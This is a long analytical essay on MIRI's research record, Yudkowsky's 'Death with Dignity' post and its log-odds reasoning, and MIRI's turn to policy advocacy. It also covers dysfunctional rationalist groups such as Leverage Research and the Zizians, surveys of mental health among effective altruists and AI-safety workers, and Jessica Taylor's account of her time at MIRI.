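### Theorems, recruits and laboratories

Much of MIRI's research was mathematics about idealised reasoners, a field known as agent foundations. One result concerns two programs playing a game in which each gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program can read the other's code and follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate". It looks as though they will wait for each other forever.

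Two programs that each cooperate if they can prove the other will cooperate do end up cooperating, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of it, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and two programs with enough time to search for it will cooperate. A program that always betrays gains nothing against them, because they can't prove that it will cooperate.

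This is a surprising result about how machines might trust one another, but it doesn't show how to give a machine good goals. A contributor credited in MIRI's paper with the main idea later called the field extremely fun and said he saw little connection between it and the AIs now being developed. A defender of the field answered that before Newton and Darwin, motion and life also looked too messy for simple laws, and that hardly anyone had looked for such laws of intelligence. He conceded that some subjects remain messy.

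MIRI also drew able people into the subject. At its November 2012 workshop, Paul Christiano began work on how a mathematical system can assign probabilities to its own statements. Later, at OpenAI, he helped develop a method for training AI on human judgements. Yudkowsky has said that Christiano's foundational ideas are all wrong, but that Christiano is one of the few people trying to have any. So even MIRI's best recruits don't count as successes by Yudkowsky's standard. Karnofsky's later organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI money, so he must have come to think better of it than he did in 2012.

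Yudkowsky's influence on the AI laboratories is harder to count as an achievement. In the 2023 post, Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI and helped DeepMind get funded. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, he helped two of the leading competitors enter a race that will kill everyone. This is part of Wei Dai's complaint about his legacy. Nobody knows how much later the race would have begun without him.

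In December 2020, Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI repeated the judgement in its 2024 strategy update.

The failure is weak evidence about whether Yudkowsky's advice is good. If the advice raises a team's chance of solving a problem this hard from 1 to 5 per cent, a team that follows it will still fail 95 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for a team that doesn't. Someone who thought it equally likely that the advice works this well or does nothing should lower the probability that it works only from 50 to 49 per cent after seeing one team that followed it fail. One success would have raised that probability to 83 per cent, provided that nobody had picked the team because it succeeded.

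MIRI's behavior when its work went badly is better evidence. It publicly admitted failure and dropped what had failed, as people should if they care more about solving the problem than about having tried. One defender of the original plan said the plan failed gracefully. Its first stage was mathematics, so the team could get stuck there without endangering anyone. But MIRI is older than the essays, and there is no institute with the same people and money but a different outlook to compare it with, so its honesty may come from the kind of people who gave the advice rather than from the advice itself.

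### "Death with dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that MIRI had not solved AI alignment, that nobody else would solve it in time, and that humanity would almost certainly die. He said it was hard to keep working when doubling the chance of survival only took it from 0% to 0%. So he suggested that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he defined as an improvement in the log odds of survival.

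The post's date confused people, as did its ending, where Yudkowsky tells a questioner that it was all an April Fool's joke. A colleague then explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and that last answer were jokes. He added that MIRI had not given up and didn't require its staff to think this way. In a survey he had run the year before, the five MIRI researchers who replied put the chance of failure at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

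Yudkowsky spent most of the post arguing that people who expect to lose should not adopt a clever scheme and act as if it will work on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise. He pointed out that people who reason like this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If a plan needs five things to go right and each has an independent 30 per cent chance, the plan works about once in 400 attempts. Meanwhile, its author has stopped preparing for the world he will probably be in. Yudkowsky thought unexpected good luck would help only people who had kept facing the facts and had the resources to use it.

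Yudkowsky also wrote that people should not lie, rob banks or break other moral rules in desperation. He argued that such acts would not save the world in practice, so people would be giving up their ethics for nothing. Some people, he wrote, see the money given to the poor as a consequence of a bank robbery, but not the damage to trust. He told them to stop reasoning about consequences and rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour.

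One commenter objected that a rule-breaking strategy is worth adopting if it raises humanity's chance of survival by even 1 in 100,000. Others replied that people are so bad at judging such small effects that they often mistake a loss for a gain. For example, the strategy might also have a 1 in 1,000 chance of discrediting honest work on AI safety, which would lower the chance of survival by five percentage points. That is an expected loss of 5 in 100,000, five times the supposed gain.

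This is a good argument against desperate schemes, but it restrains only people who accept that their own scheme will fail. Yudkowsky said that he was relatively safe to be around because he would do nothing extreme and unethical "unless it would really actually save the world". Someone more hopeful could decide that his own scheme would save the world. Yudkowsky made a safer argument in 2008, that people should not cheat to seize power even when it seems good for the tribe. It is safer because it gives people a reason to distrust their own judgement that cheating would do good.

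### Measuring survival in bits

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 50 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 66.7 per cent chance is odds of 2 to 1. Yudkowsky measured dignity in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the odds, so doubling the odds adds one bit.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points |
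|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | From 1:999 to 1:499 | About 1 | 0.1 |
| From 50% to 66.7% | From 1:1 to 2:1 | 1 | 16.7 |

The two improvements are equal in bits, but if eight billion people are at risk, the first saves eight million of them in expectation and the second saves about 1.3 billion.

The unit is useful because improvements to the odds multiply. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1 per cent and ten projects each double the odds. The first project raises the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, and its staff may feel that they have wasted their time. By the time nine projects have succeeded, the chance is about 34 per cent, and the tenth raises it to about 51. All ten contributed equally, and each counts as one bit. People who disagree about how likely disaster is can also agree that a project would double the odds, since that adds one bit whether they start from 0.1 per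 cent or from 50.

Bits can also mislead. One commenter compared a guaranteed 0.5 per cent chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to produce a 0.1 per cent or a 1 per cent chance. The gamble is better because it gives humanity a 0.55 per cent chance overall. But someone who averages the log odds of its two outcomes gets the equivalent of about 0.32 per cent, and will turn it down. Working out the overall probability first and then converting it to bits avoids this mistake.

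People also need the probability of survival to decide how hard to work. One bit is a doubling of the odds of survival, and a small fraction of a bit adds about 250 times as much to the probability when it is 50 per cent as when it is 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky accepted this. He wrote that he had fought hardest when he thought the probability was near 50 per cent, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard.

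Karnofsky disagreed with Yudkowsky about where humanity stood. *Success without dignity* (2023) describes how people might avoid catastrophe largely by luck, without the careful, coordinated effort that Yudkowsky thought they would need. If things could still go many different ways, extra effort was worth more than Yudkowsky's figures implied, so Karnofsky didn't mean that people could relax.

### Lower aims or the same refusal of false hope?

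Many readers thought Yudkowsky had given up. One of the first to reply said that helping humanity die with dignity was emotionally the same as surrender, and that he didn't want to look back, if humanity survived, and find that this had become his goal. Another said that the outcome matters, not how hard people try, a view in keeping with Yudkowsky's own essays from 2008.

*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short summary, likens the change of goal to the mistake Yudkowsky had attacked in *Trying to Try*, though its writer thought the change would still distort people's plans less than false hope does. The comparison is only partly fair. Someone who aims only to have tried can succeed just by making an effort, whereas even a heroic effort earns no dignity if it does nothing for humanity's chances. The goals are similar in practice, because nobody can measure how much an effort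 changed those chances, even afterwards. People have to grade their work by their own estimates, and Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that almost any plan lets its author believe he has maximised his chances.

*Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* told readers not to raise their estimate of success above what they honestly thought, and not to settle into believing they would lose. The 2022 post keeps the first instruction and largely drops the second. Yudkowsky still wanted people to fight, and he thought careful work would leave them better placed if he turned out to be wrong in some lucky way. But he told them not to set their hearts on surviving, and he no longer asked them to draw their motivation from the intention to win.

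Other people wanted to keep that intention. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), the LessWrong user landfish accepted Yudkowsky's goal of raising the log odds but found his name for it depressing, since dying with dignity usually means that a terminally ill person stops fighting. He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind looks for an "out", a card that could still win the game, and plays to be ready if she draws it. She knows she will probably lose but keeps trying to win until the game is over. Landfish had heard from a leading alignment researcher who was less motivated because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail.

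His critics answered that a card player knows what is in her deck, but people working on AI don't know all their outs (the ways they could still win) and can easily ruin one they haven't noticed. Suppose a player has 40 cards left and one of them wins, giving her a 2.5 per cent chance on the next draw. If nothing else can save her, she should stake everything on that card. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that her opponent will make a mistake that saves her, and staking everything halves that chance, she gives up five percentage points to gain 2.5. One commenter added that 100 people each playing to a different out could get in one another's way.

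Landfish replied that finding outs is most of the work, and that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. A defender of Yudkowsky's version thought that people can often sense which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero. Both slogans recommend much the same conduct, but which one keeps someone working depends on the person. Another commenter therefore advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked.

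### From research to public advocacy

Two months after the dignity post, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't consider any of the difficulties in alignment impossible, even for ordinary human science, given 100 years and unlimited retries. He gave an example from neural networks. Each unit in a network applies a simple function to its input to produce its output. For decades most researchers used an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Then they found that a much simpler function, which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, worked much better. Yudkowsky expected the first people who had to align a very powerful AI to be using the equivalent of sigmoids, with no chance to try again.

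In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that years of work can make a problem stop looking impossible. By 2022 he thought there weren't enough years left. If time is the obstacle, the obvious response is to get more of it by stopping everyone from building the AI.

In his 2023 TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for governments to agree to shut down the most advanced AI work and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by military force if necessary. The article opened what MIRI called its new wave of public outreach. In a discussion of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader supported treaties that governments would enforce but warned that this didn't justify similarly extreme acts by private individuals, and cited the dignity post.

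In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research from then on. It explained in its April newsletter that it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time (MIRI, 2024).

This reversed Yudkowsky's reasoning of 2013, when he argued that MIRI should do the job itself because civilisation wasn't doing it. Now MIRI's success depended on civilisation. The goal was still human survival, and *Make an Extraordinary Effort* recommends giving up a familiar method that has failed. One commenter on MIRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum called the change rational and humble but wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge could do work that needed quite different skills. MIRI later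 added research on policy, including an agenda called *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which appears on the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page.

Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to the general public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and that countries should therefore agree not to build one. The book became a bestseller, but by their own much harder standard, Yudkowsky and Soares succeed only if nobody builds a superintelligence before someone knows how to make it safe.

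One critic of such an agreement noted that the great powers built nuclear weapons before they signed treaties limiting them, and kept enough to destroy the world. A ban on superintelligence would make them give up the most powerful technology before they had it. The comparison is discouraging, but a nuclear weapon can protect the country that owns it. If leaders came to believe that a superintelligence would kill their own citizens too, they would have much less reason to want one first. As of October 2026, no treaty banned superintelligence. Some executives at the AI laboratories were by then asking for outside limits, but there is no good evidence that MIRI persuaded them.

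MIRI's most recent account of its plans was not very specific. During its fundraiser at the end of 2025, a representative told potential donors that MIRI meant to try things unlike anything it had tried before, so its past would not help them much in judging its future projects. He offered the book as a partial exception, because publishing it had also been new to MIRI and had gone well.

That is reasonable evidence that MIRI can win public attention. But a donor who can't use the record of the old projects needs another way to tell whether the new ones are working, which Karnofsky also asked for in 2012. MIRI could provide one by predicting what will have changed by a given date, such as how many governments will have publicly supported a halt.

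## Interviews and surveys of the community

Most people who read Yudkowsky never worked at MIRI, but some of them moved to the Bay Area, joined group houses or small research organisations, and tried to live by what they had read. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, which Ozy Brennan published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025, investigates why several of these groups went badly wrong. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with groups in or near the rationalist community, and also spoke to people who remembered its early years.

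Brennan belongs to the community, and the interviewees included Brennan's former partners, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. People who would have refused to talk to an outsider spoke frankly, but Brennan may share their assumptions or want to protect them. Brennan also looked mostly at groups that had failed, so the article can't show how often such groups fail.

Brennan thought the community as a whole worked well, though perhaps half a dozen small groups had developed very strange beliefs. Some of these groups had done no harm. The article focuses on three that had: the Zizians, the organisation Leverage Research, and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival.

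### Getting out of bed for the universe

Mike Blume lived in Benton House, the first rationalist group house, whose founders wanted to recruit talented young people. He had been depressed, lonely and unemployed. He told Brennan that he would wake up tired and remind himself that the "lightcone", the whole future of the observable universe, depended on him getting out of bed and learning to program. His mood improved and he got more done. Looking back, he thought nobody could keep this up forever. "You burn out on it eventually," he said. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities.

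Taken literally, Blume's thought was grandiose, since the universe did not depend on whether he got up, but he used it to do something modest and useful. However, he recalled it many years later, after his life had gone well, and someone else might have had the same thought and stayed in bed feeling guilty. Brennan gave much of the credit to the people around Blume, who helped him turn his idealism into skills. Others from groups that worked well remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

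Even a harmful group could help some of its members discover what they were able to do. One man had spent years in a dead-end job before the leader of Black Lotus put him in charge of building the camp. He worked sixteen-hour days, managed a dozen people and found that he was good at it. He also told Brennan that the abuse in the group was real.

### Importance and guilt

Members of Leverage Research and the Zizians felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived. A person familiar with the Zizians told Brennan that the appeal was "a story in which they matter." He said that giving every action great meaning was empowering, but also "a great trigger for becoming obsessed with whether you're a bad person".

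This is the best evidence in the interviews that grandiosity and distress can have the same cause. If the fate of humanity depends on you, your abilities matter enormously, and so does every hour you waste. The same interviewee thought that people in this state lose their sense of scale, so that a gunfight with the police can seem no more unusual than an argument about who washed the dishes.

Brennan partly blamed early rationalist writing, including the Sequences and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, for emphasising a lone hero who defies an uncaring world. In practice, saving the world involves filling in forms, making small changes to code and testing which social media posts people read. Most rationalists get used to this, as Blume did, but some want to do something as dramatic as the danger they face.

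The criticism applies to *Beyond the Reach of God* and the novel's idea of heroic responsibility, but it applies less well to the advice on effort, because Yudkowsky also told readers not to make an effort more heroic than it had to be. Several interviewees told Brennan that the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult, but they were judging hundreds of posts, and Brennan did not single out the seven essays.

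Brennan thought the Sequences implicitly promised that anyone who learned to think better could solve all their problems and join a small elite shaping humanity's future. Readers who believed this often wanted an authority to perfect them and then give them a part in the plan. Yudkowsky showed little interest in that role. He avoided community-building and surrounded himself with people who disagreed with him, so some readers looked for someone else to fill it.

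### Housing, isolation and ten-hour conversations

The people most attracted by that promise often had serious problems already. Most members of the dysfunctional groups were in a precarious position, for example because they were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or barely able to pay for a bed in one of the most expensive parts of the United States. Many were transgender, and some of them had lost their families' support. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, told Brennan that people could have very different experiences of the same organisation. She thought a major factor was whether they felt secure enough to object or leave.

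Leverage Research made leaving hard, partly by accident. Its researchers lived together to save money and mostly socialised and dated within the group. The organisation provided meals and transport, handled their post, and looked after them when its own psychological sessions caused a crisis. A researcher who quit could lose a job, a home, a therapist and most of his friends at once. The teams also kept their work secret from one another, so healthy teams couldn't correct the others.

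Those sessions grew out of Connection Theory, Leverage's attempt at a complete account of how people's goals and beliefs fit together. Members drew charts of their minds and practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then saying what they really believed. Someone who was briefly irritated might report that he didn't love his partner, and end the relationship because of it. Some researchers later decided that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor, but many came to believe that the occult was real, and eventually factions fought each other with rituals.

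Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves had caused much of the harm. Leverage had no single wrongdoer, so it did not fit the view, common among academics who study such groups, that beliefs are a leader's excuses for control. A trainer who broke somebody down in a six-hour session might be unable to sleep because of panic attacks caused by a session she had undergone herself.

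Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously", meaning that they notice what a belief implies and act on it. They also admire "agency", the willingness to pursue a goal by unusual means. Brennan thought these two virtues were dangerous together, because someone who acts on an unusual theory can't draw on a long record of other people's experience. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, told Brennan that rationalists who distrust experts may decide to work things out for themselves, and that some aren't smart enough to do it well. She said others still leave their thinking to someone else, "but not to the typical authorities".

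### Groups with something to build

Brennan found that groups tended to work well when they had a task in the outside world, such as writing papers for publication, learning to program or building a giant dome at Burning Man. They tended to go wrong when they spent their time on long conversations about psychology and each other. One person described tense ten-hour discussions about whether eating the last crisp showed an intention to let down one's comrades.

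The same pattern appeared inside Leverage, where a team developing a cryptocurrency was healthier than the teams that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds. The comparison is useful because the teams shared an employer and a way of life. But nobody assigned people to teams at random, and calmer people may have preferred to work on the cryptocurrency.

CFAR seems to be an exception, since it teaches techniques for thinking. Brennan thought CFAR had avoided Leverage's worst problems because it mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped techniques that didn't seem to help them.

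If people in healthy and unhealthy groups had read mostly the same things, their reading can't explain why one team built a cryptocurrency and another performed rituals. It may still have influenced both by persuading them that the stakes were enormous and that ordinary methods would fail. Whether a bad method then lasted for years would depend more on outsiders being able to see it and object than on what the group had read.

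Brennan described how the wish to save humanity can trap people. Many rationalists expect advanced AI soon and think it will kill everyone unless people make a heroic effort. That makes it hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist, but many of them lack the skills for AI research or policy. They collect rejections, drift between small grants or, if they are less fortunate, join a dysfunctional group. Some spend hours discussing their psychology because curing their own procrastination seems like the only thing they can do to prevent extinction. Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that exceptional talent was only the minimum requirement, but someone who believes everybody will die can't easily take that as permission to do something else.

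One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Brennan took this seriously, and the interviews don't rule it out. To show that the writing raised the risk of dysfunction, a researcher would need to compare these groups with equally isolated groups of young people who had never read it.

### The Zizians

Brennan attributed the Zizians' violence mainly to an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how to make choices. They believed that one should always escalate when threatened. The usual argument for such a policy is that people have no reason to threaten you if they know in advance that you will fight no matter what. But if a fight does you 100 times as much harm as giving in, the policy leaves you better off only if it prevents more than 99 threats in 100. It doesn't deter people who don't know about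 it, or who would confront you anyway.

None of the seven essays recommends this policy. Brennan admitted that any account of the Zizians was speculative, because the group had no former members to interview and its members had cut themselves off from their friends. The clearest sign that ideas mattered was the case of Maximilian Snyder, who is accused of murdering the landlord Curtis Lind. Snyder seems to have had little contact with the group's alleged leader, Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, apart from reading her blog. That suggests writing can influence someone who has never lived with a group, but the writing in this case was LaSota's rather than Yudkowsky's.

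WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), an Associated Press report, links the group to six deaths since 2022. One member died during an attack on Lind in California, and Lind was killed later. The other four were Michelle Zajko's parents, who died in Pennsylvania, and a US Border Patrol agent and another Zizian, who died in a shootout in Vermont. In June 2026, prosecutors charged Zajko with murdering her parents, whom she has denied killing. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name Zizian and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

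Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering the border agent, David Maland, and could face the death penalty. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported that her case had its first hearing in more than a year on 28 September. The authorities say she fired without warning during a traffic stop. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) reports that her lawyers dispute the official account of what led up to the shooting. They say agents had decided to remove her and her companion from the car by force, although the agents already knew his visa was valid. Brennan's explanation of the shootout assumes facts that no jury has yet decided.

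Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported on 12 November that LaSota will represent herself against a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive. Andy Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* is openly hostile to the group but confirms that she has pleaded not guilty and that nobody has charged her with any of the killings. Two people have faced charges in California for about four years over the 2022 attack on Lind. Ngo's *Zizian Death Cult Murder Trial Delayed Again* gives January 2027 as the tentative trial date.

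### Surveys of effective altruists

The behavior of a few violent people is weak evidence about thousands of ordinary readers. Surveys include more of those readers, but the largest ones on mental health were of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money or careers. Many effective altruists are also rationalists or work on AI safety, but some have never read Yudkowsky.

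In 2018, volunteers surveyed 303 effective altruists. Forty-five per cent said a professional had diagnosed them with at least one mental disorder, and 71 per cent either had a diagnosis or suspected they had an undiagnosed disorder. Over the previous two weeks, the respondents had together worked 16,737 hours and missed 1,758 hours, or nearly six each, because of their mental health.

The analyst compared the 45 per cent with national estimates, all about 25 per cent or lower. The comparison is unfair to effective altruists, because the survey asked whether people had ever had a diagnosis, while national estimates usually count those who have a disorder in a given year. People with mental health problems were also more likely to be interested in a survey on mental health. The analyst concluded that there was certainly some kind of selection, but couldn't tell whether people with mental health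 problems were more likely to join the movement or only more likely to answer the survey.

The same survey offers a rough test of whether greater involvement is harmful. The analyst ran 20 comparisons between measures of involvement, such as attending meetings, and measures of mental illness. In 17 of them, the more involved people were slightly healthier, but none of the results was statistically significant. This is some evidence against a large harmful effect, but it is weaker than it may seem, because all the comparisons used the same 303 people, and anyone who became ill and left the movement was unlikely to be among them.

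A 2021 survey collected 352 responses but focused on people who were struggling, so it can't show how common their problems were. About 190 people answered a second survey in 2023. Their average satisfaction with life was 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.3 in the European Union in 2018, before the pandemic. Over a quarter said that they had, or thought they had, a depressive disorder, and similar numbers said the same of anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. More than half struggled with concentration. People chose whether to take part in the survey.

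A general survey avoids part of this problem, since mental health isn't people's reason for taking it. One critic of the 2018 results therefore recommended the 2020 reader survey of Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists. In that survey, 993 respondents identified as effective altruists. But the blog's author is a psychiatrist, and he may attract readers with a personal interest in psychiatry.

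### People working on AI safety in 2026

The most recent figures come from *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), a July 2026 podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Greenberg, who runs a website of psychological tools, had surveyed people working on AI, other risks to human survival, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in the field.

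Very few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but most found the work psychologically hard. The typical respondent picked six difficulties from a list. Burnout affected 59 per cent and guilt 56 per cent. Fifty-two per cent said their difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving.

People in other demanding jobs report similar problems. An online commenter used a chatbot to collect figures on young academics, some of which are in this table:

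| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Young academics |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 68% had trouble switching off from work | 78% of doctoral students put work-life balance among their five main concerns |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% of a group of Australian doctoral students often felt this |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry about work | 17% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms |
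| Leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of their mental health |

The rows don't measure quite the same things. Someone can worry about work without having clinically significant anxiety, and many people with clinically significant symptoms would not receive a diagnosis if they saw a doctor. If very few of Greenberg's respondents had a clinical disorder, they may have been healthier than the doctoral students in that respect.

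Comparison groups also select themselves. The Harvard Crimson (2018) reported on a mental health survey of Harvard graduate students in four subjects. The university had surveyed the economics students two years earlier and found that many had symptoms of depression and anxiety. The other three departments joined after approaching the university's health service, perhaps because they already suspected a problem.

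The commenter who made the comparison thought that long hours, insecure jobs and competition for status might explain much of the distress in AI safety. He suspected that people in the field preferred to blame the importance of their work because this was more flattering. Somebody replied that AI safety has far more money than academia, so similar levels of distress suggest that thinking about catastrophe adds to it. But much of the money pays for short fellowships. One training programme checked on 18 participants five months after their extended fellowships. Only about three had jobs at established organisations, and three were unemployed.

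Both explanations are probably partly right. In Greenberg's survey, 22 per cent reported a fear of death, far fewer than had trouble switching off from work, so ordinary pressures seem more common than fear of extinction. But guilt about resting may come from both, because people who believe that lives depend on their work have a reason for guilt that most young academics don't.

Greenberg and Rodriguez also discussed what attracts people to the work. Rodriguez had felt a kind of high when she first came to believe in threats to human survival, and therapists told her this was common. Greenberg thought people in many fields are drawn to the feeling of having special knowledge about the fate of the world. Rodriguez added that she wanted to work hard partly to be admired. That motive is milder than feeling like one of the most important people in history, and many ambitious people would recognise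 it.

Isolation may simply depend on where someone lives. In a survey of AI safety workers in Australia and New Zealand, about two thirds often or sometimes felt lonely or disconnected. Their distance from colleagues is an obvious reason that doesn't involve Yudkowsky's essays.

### Who was already anxious?

None of these surveys seems to have included a question about whether people had read Yudkowsky's essays on attempting the impossible. Questions about how people found LessWrong, or how much of the Sequences they have read, would not show what effect these seven essays had. Brennan believed that the Sequences had drawn the community together, which makes it likely that many early members knew them but doesn't show how those members would have felt without them.

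Anxious people may also be more likely to become devoted readers of this kind of writing. Suppose that 1,000 people out of 10,000 are prone to anxiety, and that 3 per cent of them become devoted readers, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. Of the 120 devoted readers, 30 would be prone to anxiety. That is 25 per cent, two and a half times the rate among the 10,000, even though the writing made nobody anxious. Greenberg may be an example. He described himself as a lifelong worrier whose mind has always looked for things that could go wrong, a habit that would also make someone good at noticing dangers.

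Something similar can happen when people decide whether to answer a survey. Suppose 300 of 1,000 workers have burned out, and 15 per cent of them reply, compared with 5 per cent of the others. The survey will get 45 replies from burned-out workers and 35 from the rest, so 56 per cent of the sample will be burned out, when the true rate is 30 per cent. Greenberg gave no response rate, so nobody can tell how far this affected his results.

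Beliefs about AI also make the essays' effect harder to isolate. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people attending a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers on AI safety and other threats to human survival. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. A risk that high is frightening with or without the essays. Greenberg pointed out that many people were deeply afraid of nuclear war in the early 1960s, long before Yudkowsky was born.

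Researchers could learn more by questioning people when they first join the community and again each year, even if they leave. They would have to ask about people's earlier mental health, their beliefs about extinction and which essays they had read. The existing surveys would be hard to use this way because mostly different people answer each one. In a LessWrong survey from about 2023, 540 people answered a question about whether they had taken an earlier survey, and only 166 said they had.

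## First-person accounts of dedication and distress

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor (2021) described what drew her to AI safety work and what she thought went wrong. Taylor, one of the people Brennan later quoted, finished a master's degree in computer science at Stanford and chose a job at MIRI over a better-paid one at Google. She worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She thought its work was probably much more important than Google's, and she liked the smart, ambitious people there, who based the way they talked and lived on the Sequences.

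Yudkowsky's writing therefore helped MIRI recruit an able researcher, mostly by gathering people she wanted to work with. She had already arrived at several of its ideas on her own. She credited the Sequences as a whole rather than any of the seven essays. Julian Morrison named one of the essays in 2008, but not as a reason for choosing a career in AI.

Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR for years and recruited people to work on AI risk, wrote in an online discussion in autumn 2025 that the Sequences and the Harry Potter novel had sent out a huge signal to "come here if you want to be meaningful", with the message that everything except this work was meaningless. Many people came, and she thought almost nobody felt responsible for them. She didn't think Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book had the same fault, because it presents AI risk as important without undermining the meaning people find in their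 own lives.

Some people stayed in the field despite strong discouragement. One had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months before attending a CFAR workshop in 2015. A senior member of the community then said this person was probably not smart enough to work on alignment. The newcomer kept going because other senior people disagreed, and two years later the critic admitted the mistake. Yudkowsky would have approved of the persistence, but the newcomer credited other people's encouragement rather than his writing.

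### Jessica Taylor's time at MIRI

Taylor enjoyed her first two years at MIRI. She did some of her best research there and met many of her friends through it. She dated the trouble to 2017, when leaders at MIRI and CFAR came to expect human-level AI much sooner than before. MIRI became secretive and told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project would then have to admit to having one. Instead, they were supposed to go to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

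Taylor doubted that AI was so close and wanted to publish a blog post estimating when it would arrive. People discouraged her, saying that open discussion among rationalists would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. She wrote that it was no surprise she came to believe her own thoughts could destroy the world, after more than a year of hearing that a blog post might help destroy it.

Someone in the community also told Taylor that if she expected AI to arrive later than Yudkowsky did, she must think she was better than him at judging how to reason. This reasoning used modest epistemology, which Yudkowsky had attacked, as a reason to defer to him. Taylor added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject the argument.

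Two of the ideas Taylor described closely resemble Yudkowsky's advice. One was about responsibility. She noticed all the ways other people weren't up to solving the alignment problem, decided she had special skills, and concluded that solving it was "uniquely my job". This is very close to Harry's speech to Hermione, although she did not cite it.

The other was the claim that MIRI could outpace the rest of the world because its people were "actually trying". In *Trying to Try*, Yudkowsky wanted people to check whether their plans would achieve their goals. By Taylor's account, people around MIRI and CFAR also claimed that they could tell when a mind was really trying and make it do so more often. They spent a great deal of time "debugging" one another, looking for faults in each other's thinking and trying to fix them. It is much harder for a person to check whether she is really trying than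 whether her plan would work, and if she fails she can always suspect that she wasn't really trying.

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break. She had been taking psychedelic drugs as part of an attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once, which she later called overly ambitious. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two weeks in a halfway house, then had months of severe depression. During the psychosis she believed she was intrinsically evil, and for several days she was afraid to move in case she harmed the people around her. She described this as intense scrupulosity.

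She still didn't regret choosing MIRI. She thought ordinary companies often damage their employees' mental health too, and had no reason to believe that Google or a university would have been better for her. She objected to groups claiming that their work was rare and important while hiding the information others would need to check the claim. She didn't object to the belief itself, since anyone who solves a very hard problem has done something special.

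### Disagreement about the causes

Soares, Taylor's former boss, replied that he was sad about what had happened to her and thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. But he felt that she had misunderstood him. She had written that he often spoke of the need for a plan to save the world, such as using a limited AI to design nanotechnology that could create a computer copy of a human mind. He said the nanotechnology plan was only his best concrete idea at the time and that he had never had much confidence in it. When he said "we" should do it, he had meant humanity, but she may have thought he meant MIRI. He remembered frequent such misunderstandings before she left.

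Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, thought Taylor had left out the most important cause. In a comment under her account, he said she had belonged to a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become its critic. Alexander claimed that the circle taught people that society, MIRI and CFAR were corrupt, and encouraged them to take drugs, and that the combination had led to a cluster of psychoses. He admitted he didn't have hard evidence for every point.

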